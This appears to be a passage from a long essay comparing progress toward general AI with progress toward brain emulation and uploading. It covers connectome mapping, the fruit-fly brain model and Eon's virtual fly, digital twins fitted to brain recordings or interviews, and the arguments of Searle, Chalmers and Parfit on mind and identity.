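Many critics have thought that the real barrier is common sense about the physical world. Driverless cars are the best evidence that a machine can have enough of it for one job. Waymo's cars do well by Rapaport's standard, which is having fewer serious accidents than people do. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

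Waymo's cars drive themselves within mapped areas and with some human help. When a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars blocked junctions that a human driver would have known how to cross. The company explained that the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that too many requests arrived at once.

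Household robots were much further behind in 2025. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot, and offered to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one, a person controlled it for every chore she saw. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, had more success with a program called π0.5, whose skills transferred to new places. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. Even a robot that broke only one glass in a hundred would be a poor household helper, and a home contains thousands of objects that people move around every day.

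### Uneven ability

The leading language models are no longer narrow. The same model can find a new algorithm, learn an unfamiliar game and monitor a training run, and its users only have to change the prompt. Gato was also broad, but its work was mediocre, whereas some of what these models do is beyond nearly every human specialist.

The failures count against calling the models general. A mathematician who could prove VP ≠ VNP could surely learn to write dependable server code or load a dishwasher, but as Mitchell warned, an AI's success at one task does not guarantee that it can learn others. So far, AI does best where a machine can check the answer quickly, and worse where checking is slow, the instructions are incomplete or a mistake breaks something.

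Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on whom it is compared with. The median person cannot write code for serving models, so a 25% success rate is superhuman by Genewein and colleagues' standard, though an employer would find it unacceptable. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and agents that fail at more than half of a company's two-to-four-hour research tasks do not meet that standard. If progress continues at the rate METR measured, they may soon succeed at those tasks. None of this work involved measuring a brain, so it brings uploading closer only if the same systems prove useful for mapping one.

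## Mapping a brain and running the map as a program

Researchers who want to emulate a brain start by measuring a real one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the word "emulation" in much the same sense as Rapaport, for a program that reproduces a brain's inner workings, at some chosen level of detail, and not just its outputs. The work goes roughly like this:

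1. Record the activity of as many neurons as possible while the animal is alive.
2. Preserve the brain with chemicals after death.
3. Cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope.
4. Trace every neuron from slice to slice, and find the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another.
5. Infer how each connection acts: whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strongly and how fast.
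6. Write equations for the neurons and run them all together.
7. Connect the program to a body, simulated or robotic, that supplies sensations and carries out movements.
8. Compare the result with the living animal, both in behaviour and in the activity of its neurons.

Slicing destroys the brain, so the recordings have to come first, and nobody could go through this procedure and stay alive.

### One simulated neuron

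Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the brain of a fruit fly. For every neuron they used one of the simplest equations that neuroscientists have, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

rate of change of v = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and time is in milliseconds. The voltage at rest is −52, so v + 52 is how far it has risen. When another neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, each of its synapses onto this one adds 0.275 to g, or subtracts that amount if the connection is inhibitory. The input then fades by about a fifth every millisecond. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires a spike and v drops back to −52.

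Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 200 synapses. That sets g to 200 × 0.275 = 55. In the first millisecond the voltage rises by 55/20 = 2.75, and g falls to 44. In the next, the voltage rises by (44 − 2.75)/20, or about 2.06. Two more steps bring it past the threshold:

| Time (ms) | Input g | Voltage v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 |
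| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.58 (fires) |

A single spike arriving through 100 synapses would raise the voltage only to about −47.5 millivolts before it fell back, but two such spikes 5 milliseconds apart would make the neuron fire. The model repeats this calculation for about 127,000 neurons, using synapse counts from the fly's connectome.

### What this does to the complaint about numbers

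Like the spam filter, the simulated neuron multiplies counts by a stored number and adds up the results. It also tracks time and applies a threshold, which only takes more arithmetic. A more realistic model would divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the currents through its membrane. This would require many more numbers per neuron but no new kind of operation. An uploaded mind would therefore be a program that works entirely by arithmetic on numbers.

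People who hope to live on as emulations must believe that the right kind of arithmetic can amount to a mind, so they can't dismiss AI just because "it only follows numbers." They need another reason to think that a language model's arithmetic is the wrong kind. One possible reason is that an emulation's numbers would come from measurements of a thinking person, while a language model's come from predicting text, but they would still have to argue that this difference matters. A critic who agrees with Searle can consistently deny that either program is a mind, but must then give up on uploading.

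In practice, a brain model can also combine measured and trained numbers. Machine Learning for Science (2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system in which each artificial neuron corresponds to a real one. The wiring comes from a connectome, but the model also needs 735 values that the connectome doesn't supply. Its builders guessed these values and then improved them by training.

### Narrow programs that trace neurons

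The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. The researchers' 1970s computer was inadequate, so they traced neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Much of the saving comes from narrow programs, neural networks that follow each neuron through the images.

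These programs still sometimes split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, and people then have to find and correct the errors, which is called proofreading. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading.

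Google's PATHFINDER automates most of the checking. Its developers trained it on thousands of neurons that people had corrected, so it can score whether two fragments, if joined, would have the branches and curves of a real neuron. According to Schons, it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's figure by 80 gives about $90–260 million, no more than the cost of the imaging.

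Schons now thinks a whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, though later in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. All these figures are rough. He also says proofreading currently costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse, several times the Wellcome Trust's estimate.

The newer estimates depend on chemistry as well as software. In expansion microscopy, an absorbent polymer swells the tissue to up to twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which dyes show as different colours, making neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart. Even so, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a map of a human brain to cost about a billion dollars.

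Electron microscope images don't directly show which chemical a neuron releases, so Shiu and colleagues relied on a program's predictions of the chemical to decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.

### The worm

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Critics of uploading often point out that forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. The obstacle is not computing power, since a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, according to Schons.

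OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has so far achieved basic crawling. A more advanced model from 2024, BAAIWorm, has 136 neurons and steers a simulated body in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders had measurements from only a few types of neuron, and they set the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity.

They lack information about what the neurons do. The best recordings capture about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still, and fewer when it crawls, because its head swings and its body twists too much for tracking software to follow. When another team activated neurons one at a time and watched the rest, signals often did not travel as expected from the connectome. Worm neurons also release chemicals that act away from any synapse, and no simulation yet accounts for most of these.

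Schons replies to the critics that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. This explains the failure fairly well, but the critics are still right that a connectome is not enough. Variation between individuals is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to copy one. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, and it is unclear how much these differences matter.

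### What the fly's wiring predicted

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its wiring predicts a good deal. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same constants and adjusted only one number, the 0.275. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

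They also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though always predicting "no" would have been right about 87%, because few types trigger extension. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

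One of the model's successes was a discovery about a group of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong enough, and experiments confirmed both predictions. This matters more than reproducing known results, which is what most such models had done, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

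Some of the errors have likely explanations. Every neuron in the model stays silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model therefore missed one type of neuron that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitor. It was also wrong about a neuron that seems to act through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

### The "uploaded" fly

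In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to its food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected the 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. When the fly touches sugar or virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies work out the leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should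 make the fly turn. The model's visual system is active in the video, but Eon Systems calls this "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

The brain model therefore only selected among a few behaviours already built into the body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same.

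Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team supported this criticism with an experiment. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result, which they call a digital sphinx, could walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who says that even a random network might do as well as Eon's, and that the company had not published enough detail to tell. An obvious check would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu had done in 2024.

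Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly is "not a full blown copy". Carboncopies, which supports emulation, also criticized the announcement and called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success. The 2024 experiments are much better evidence than the video because they compared the model's predictions with living flies and its wiring with shuffled wiring.

In *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research announced in September 2026 that it and its partners had mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the previously missing nerve cord. It is the largest brain map so far. The map has 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections and took an estimated 44 person-years of proofreading, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Only 40.1% of the connections run between two proofread neurons.

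Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that most do not show a connectome turning sensation into movement. One fly could play only the music track its builder had trained it on, and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the behavior.

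Neither the 2024 model nor Eon's fly can learn, because their connection strengths stay fixed. This matters less for a fly than it would for a person. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what their brains do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. A person emulated this way might hold a thought for a moment, if activity kept circulating among her neurons, but she could not form a lasting memory.

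### Fish, mice and people

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, but it is a vertebrate and its brain is transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same animal's brain to map its wiring. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. It is very rare to have both activity and wiring data from one animal, and the combination will let researchers test how well a brain's wiring predicts its activity.

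A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. Software detected about 523 million synapses in that volume, which contains about 120,000 neurons, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reports models of particular regions, such as a 230,000-neuron section of the visual cortex. Nobody has a model of a whole mouse brain based on its actual wiring.

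The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest detailed map of it covers about one cubic millimetre, and by 2025 people had proofread 104 of the map's roughly 16,000 neurons. Imaging a whole brain at this level of detail would produce 1 to 1.4 billion terabytes of data, according to the website for the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such a simulation on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from a scan of one team member's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real one has. The simulation shows that computers can handle 86 billion simple equations, but it provides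 almost no information about how any person's brain works.

### Why data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues find the same imbalance throughout the field. Hardware will be a problem for emulating mammals, mainly because of the memory needed and the time it takes to move data between chips. Computers are good enough for worms, fish and flies, but those models are still incomplete because researchers don't know what values to put in the equations. Shiu, who owns part of Eon, co-wrote the report, so it wasn't written by people hostile to emulation.

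The simulated neuron's voltage would rise in the same way with 200 synapses of strength 0.275 as with 100 of strength 0.55. A connectome gives only the number of synapses, so Shiu and colleagues had to assume that they are all equally strong. Recordings of brain activity can help correct such assumptions, but they may not be enough. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to activate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

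Recording lags far behind mapping in the larger animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | all, in about ten individuals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in early 2026 | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | all | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
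| Human | 86 billion | less than 0.0001% of the brain | small local samples |

Even the high percentages overstate how much brain activity was recorded, because they don't reflect how often each neuron was measured. The zebrafish recording measured each neuron about once per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. In mice, the best optical methods measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times as many.

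Microscopes can work through a preserved brain slowly, but neural activity has to be recorded in a living one, which must survive the process, and light does not reach far into it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to record every neuron of a mammal in the foreseeable future. They propose to measure small animals as completely as possible and learn from them how a neuron's connections and proteins determine what it does. Researchers could then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows yet whether rules from fish and flies would hold for people, or which biological details an emulation can leave out. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but no comparable store of brain data exists, so researchers have to produce nearly all of it in the laboratory.

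### Whether general AI would come first

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could exist within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute gives similar dates, but its estimate is not independent because one of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 report. The human emulation would probably not be an upload, because Schons expects its builders to combine data from many people, which would produce a generic human brain without anyone's memories.

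AI has been moving much faster. Schons estimates that the data neural recordings capture per second has grown about a thousandfold in 40 years. At their current rate of doubling, the time horizons that METR measures would grow that much in three years. The two figures measure different things, and neither trend has to continue. But for emulation to come first, AI would have to slow down sharply or neuroscience would need much more money.

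General AI could help to build emulations by taking over the remaining proofreading, fitting the models and designing better experiments. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Many of those steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can go.

The scale of the imaging supports him. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume, so the same method would need over 40,000 microscopes to finish in five years. An AI system might well invent a faster method, and expansion microscopy may already be the start of one, but people or robots would still have to build the machines and prepare the tissue. Some waiting is unavoidable, because changes that learning makes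 to a brain over several days take several days to observe. Developers would also want to practise on animals first, because they cannot go back to a sliced human brain for a measurement they forgot to make.

General AI would therefore probably shorten the time needed to develop uploading, though not to a matter of weeks, and Genewein and colleagues may be right that even a system far beyond human level could fail to achieve it. General AI might also weaken one reason to pursue uploading. Schons took up the subject mainly because he hoped emulations would help make advanced AI safer, and he has become less sure of this as AI progress has sped up.

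## Programs fitted to brain recordings or to a person's behaviour

A shortcut to emulation would be to record what a brain or a person does in many situations and train a program to do the same, without mapping the brain's wiring. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. If the method worked well enough, it would produce something like an upload through statistical fitting alone.

### Turing's wager

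Turing doubted that anyone could work out even a small program from its behaviour. In his 1950 paper, he answered critics who said that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything people do. He replied that we might have failed to find the rules, since watching a machine doesn't reveal its rules either. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the response to an untried number, and he did not think a thousand years would be enough.

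At two seconds a reply, a thousand years would yield about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two in a million of the possible inputs. The main difficulty, though, is finding the rule, even with enough replies to identify it. If each unit of storage held one bit, about 20 replies would in principle be enough to single out the rule, because each reply carries some 53 bits of information, but there would be 2^1000 possible programs to search.

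Turing would probably still win his bet today if his program scrambled its input as thoroughly as modern encryption does. Fitting works on more regular systems, and Guerzhoy gave reasons to think people are among them. Neuroscientists can record activity inside the brain as well as behaviour, while Turing's challengers could see only the program's replies. But their models predict only approximately, and Turing asked for the exact reply to any input.

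### A model of mouse vision

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice watching videos. They then trained a neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and from the mouse's eye position, running and pupil size.

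The network has four parts. One computes what the mouse could see, given where its eyes were pointing. Another uses running and pupil size to estimate how active and attentive the animal was. The largest part, the core, extracts features from the video, and the last part predicts each neuron's activity as its own weighted mix of those features. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts.

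A neuron responds slightly differently each time the mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model could not match a recording exactly. The accuracy score therefore divides the model's correlation with the recording by the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve. If noise limited a perfect model to 0.6, a model that reached 0.42 would score 0.7. With the shared core, models of new mice passed a median score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, while models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

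The shared core also helped the model predict responses to kinds of image absent from all the training data, including still photographs, drifting stripes and flashing dots. With 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.55 on drifting stripes, while single-mouse models again needed more than an hour of video to do as well. A program that had only stored its training examples could not have done this. The model's description of each neuron also helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type and, in related work, its connections.

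The sharing is a drawback for uploading, though. The model needs little data from a new mouse because most of that mouse's model comes from other mice, but an upload is meant to preserve what is different about one individual. The model also covers only vision. It takes the mouse's running as an input, so it can predict what visual neurons will do while the mouse runs but not whether the mouse will run.

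Good predictions also don't show that the model works the way a mouse's brain does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the same model and found that it processes images differently from a mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) treats this as a general problem, because different inner workings can produce equally good predictions, just as two networks drew the same skull. One difference is plain from this model's design. A mouse has one visual cortex, but the model averages the predictions of four separately fitted versions of most of its parts (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026), which is a common way to improve predictions.

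### A fish and a hundred people

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that people sometimes confuse models of one sense with simulations of a whole brain. The zebrafish larva is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain neuron by neuron. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-hour recording of one larva to test how well programs forecast brain activity. A program receives either the last four seconds or the last four minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute for all 71,721 neurons. Part of the test uses a situation that is absent from the training data.

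Lueckmann and colleagues compared the programs with simple guesses, such as that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. Most programs did better than these guesses but still had room for improvement. The best ones worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. Programs that received a separate record for each neuron seemed to make little use of the other neurons' activity, even though neurons in a brain affect one another.

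Those effects are hard to learn because the recording contains too few measurements. It has 7,879 time steps, which gives about 565 million measurements. A model with one weight for each neuron's influence on every other would need 5.1 billion weights, or roughly nine for every measurement, so fitting alone cannot determine them all. The map of this fish's wiring, once finished, could help by ruling out connections between most pairs of neurons. For whole brains, then, fitting may serve more to supply the values a connectome lacks than to replace the connectome.

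The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford University project that will use brain scanners, because nobody can record every neuron in a living person. The project, announced in November 2026, aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. In the first experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

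Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, explains why the team needs two kinds of scanner. Functional MRI locates brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, because it tracks blood oxygen. A helmet that detects the magnetic fields of neurons times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. When Chan wrote, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

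The plan in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) depends partly on the hypothesis that a model required to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour may show more detail than either scanner can, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. This is possible, but a cubic millimetre of human brain contains thousands of neurons. If a scanner gives a total of 10 for two groups of neurons in the same spot, the split could be 7 and 3 or 3 and 7. Timing and behaviour might favour one of these, but with so many neurons in each spot, most of the fine detail would have to come from the model's assumptions.

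Neuroscientists disagree about what such models are good for. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Brunton, whose team made the digital sphinx, and Mineault, who examined the game-playing flies, debate whether a model that predicts brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. In The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, a neuroscientist worries that the models may remain "incredible prediction machines" that nobody can reduce to simple principles. This need not be a problem for uploading, since a copy could work without anyone understanding it. A more important concern for uploading, also raised in the essay, is that most results so far cover one brain region or a few similar tasks.

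Ruohan Zhang, quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?*, says that a digital twin must represent a specific individual and stay connected to that person's living brain through data. Many projects use the term more loosely. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls a program that predicts brain responses to sights and sounds "a digital twin of human neural activity", although the program does not represent a specific individual. Stanford also plans to train one model on data from many volunteers.

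### People imitated from interviews

Another approach imitates what a person says, without using brain recordings. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then put each person's transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and gave it the same survey the person had taken.

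These imitations matched 68.85% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Random guessing would have matched 27%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The 85% accuracy that many people have heard about comes from dividing 68.85 by 81.25. The adjustment is reasonable, since nobody can predict answers that people change at random, but the imitations still got almost a third of the answers wrong.

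In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and also tried adding people's answers to other survey questions:

| What the model knew about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% |

With the interview alone, the new model did hardly better than GPT-4o had in 2024, though AI had improved greatly in between. The comparison is rough, because people's own consistency was also slightly lower in the revision. But it suggests that these imitations are limited less by the model's intelligence than by the information it is given about the person, so more capable AI will not remove that limit by itself.

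Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University got weaker results in 2025. They built digital twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

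These results are compatible with Park's, partly because they measure different things. If 70% of people support a policy, a program that always answers "support" will be right 70% of the time without being able to tell any two people apart. That kind of accuracy does not raise a correlation. Park and colleagues checked for this problem in their revision. When the model was given only basic facts about a person, its answers matched that person's 61% of the time and matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. When it was given the interview and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%, so it was then imitating that particular person.

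It did much worse at predicting what people do with money in games such as dividing a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the interview and survey answers had a mean error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The model's choices were too close to those of a textbook player who only maximises earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when something is at stake.

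The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' data. Its error in the games was lower, at 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so a model can have a lower error while capturing fewer of the differences between people.

A program could score perfectly on the survey and still leave out most of a person. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the survey hardly tests for the details of someone's life. If a woman has never told anyone what she was afraid of as a child, a program fitted to her words can only invent an answer. No method of fitting can recover the missing information, whereas in Turing's wager a few replies contained enough information to determine the rule. An emulation built from her brain might have the missing information if it captured whatever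 physical changes store the memory.

### Whether the copy would have a mind

If Searle is right about programs, even a copy that got everything right, including the childhood fears, would understand nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man matches symbols according to the rules and passes out answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. He is running a program for speaking Chinese, but he still doesn't understand the language.

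Searle also considered a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is what an emulation would do. He replaced the rulebook with water pipes and valves, connected like the neurons, and had the man open and close the valves. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He concluded that simulating something does not duplicate it, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he is right, basing a program on a connectome would not give it understanding.

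But some simulations duplicate what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Searle's examples don't settle whether minds depend on a particular substance, as rain does, or are independent of it, like addition. The man's failure to understand Chinese shows little, because no single neuron understands it either, and intuitions about a system with 86 billion valves are hard to trust.

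The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument for the other side:

1. Suppose that engineers replace one of a woman's neurons with a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would.
2. Her other neurons carry on as before, so she behaves as before.
3. The engineers repeat this until no neurons are left. At every stage she acts the same, and says the same things about what she sees and feels.
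4. If she is unconscious at the end, her consciousness either vanished with a single replacement or faded over many.
5. It is hard to believe that it vanished suddenly, because everything would then depend on one neuron out of billions.
6. If it faded, there was a stage when she had only dim experiences but sincerely said that colours were as bright as ever. She would have been badly wrong about her own mind while reasoning perfectly well.
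7. Chalmers finds that hard to believe too, so he concludes that she most likely stays conscious throughout.

Critics can attack the sixth step, because people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But their reasoning is usually impaired in other ways, while the woman's is not, so the example weakens the step without refuting it. The argument also has a gap at the end, because the devices that fill her head physically signal to one another, while an upload would be a program that calculates what such devices would do. Searle could accept all seven steps and still deny that the calculation is a mind.

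The gradual-replacement argument gives much weaker support for consciousness in fitted models, because it depends on each replacement being tiny and preserving the role of one neuron. In a language model that imitates a woman from her interview, nothing corresponds to any of her neurons, so engineers could only replace her whole brain with the whole program at once. It would then be easy to believe that consciousness was suddenly lost. A fitted model of one brain region is an intermediate case, and the argument gets weaker as the region gets larger. A look-up table is the extreme case, since it gives the right replies but keeps none of the brain's organisation.

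Interview-based imitations of different people also share a single model, a problem that an emulation would not have. The same weights imitated all 1,052 of Park's participants, and only the prompt changed. If the model has a mind at all, it may be more like an actor's than like that of anyone it imitates.

### Whether the brain is enough

Mitchell objects that intelligence isn't all in the brain. She draws on research in embodied cognition, according to which even abstract thought depends on perception, action and emotion, and therefore on having a body. This counts against both fitted models and emulations, because even a perfect copy of a brain would lack part of what makes a person think the way they do.

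Removing the part of Wang and colleagues' mouse model that tracks the eyes made its predictions 2.3% less accurate, and removing the part that uses running and pupil size made them 2.8% less accurate. This is a small piece of evidence that the body affected the visual cortex measurably, but not by much. It doesn't show that a cortex could work without a body, because the mice had bodies throughout.

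An emulation could have a simulated body, as Eon's fly did. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter that argues for including the body in brain models, suggests modelling the parts on either side of a bottleneck separately and then connecting them. For example, the eye sends images to the brain through one type of cell, and the brain moves muscles only through motor neurons. Hormones in the blood bypass these bottlenecks, so a simulated body would also need some chemistry. Embodiment therefore makes uploading harder and more expensive, but it doesn't rule it out. It is a more serious problem for a program trained only on a person's text, because such a program has no place to connect a body.

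### Two copies of one person

Even if the copy were conscious, it might not be the same person, because the program could be run twice. Suppose technicians start two copies of Anna, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both remember her childhood and say they are Anna. If both were Anna, they would be the same person. But by evening they have had different days, and the technicians could switch one off while the other carried on. So they can't both be Anna, and neither is a better candidate than the other.

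One reply is that a copy is Anna only if it has no rival. Whether she survives in Oslo would then depend on whether somebody in Lima presses a button, which seems strange. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters. He thought people should care about whether someone in the future has the right kind of continuity with their memories and character, which two people can have at once. Others think that a person is a living organism, in which case no program could be Anna, however good it was.

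Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload, partly because it leaves only one successor and no sudden break. There would be more than one successor, however, if somebody read out the settings of the replacement devices and started a second copy. With destructive scanning, the program would be the same if the original somehow survived the scan, but because she dies before the copy starts, it can look as if she has moved into it. With fitted models, the original normally does survive. Park's participants went on with their lives after their interviews and had no reason to think that they also existed inside a language model.

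## What experts expected and what happened

Nobody has uploaded a mind, and people disagree about whether any machine has reached general intelligence, so both sides often appeal to what experts expect. Expert opinion is good evidence only if experts tend to be right. People have been making AI forecasts with specific dates for more than sixty years, so anyone can check how accurate they have been.

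A forecast, whether optimistic or sceptical, should count only if it names an outcome and a time. An optimistic forecast is wrong if the outcome hasn't happened by then, and a sceptical one is wrong if the outcome happens sooner than the forecast allowed. The claims that language models will never truly understand anything and that AI will change everything don't count, because nothing that happens by a given date could prove either wrong.

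### Forecasts and results

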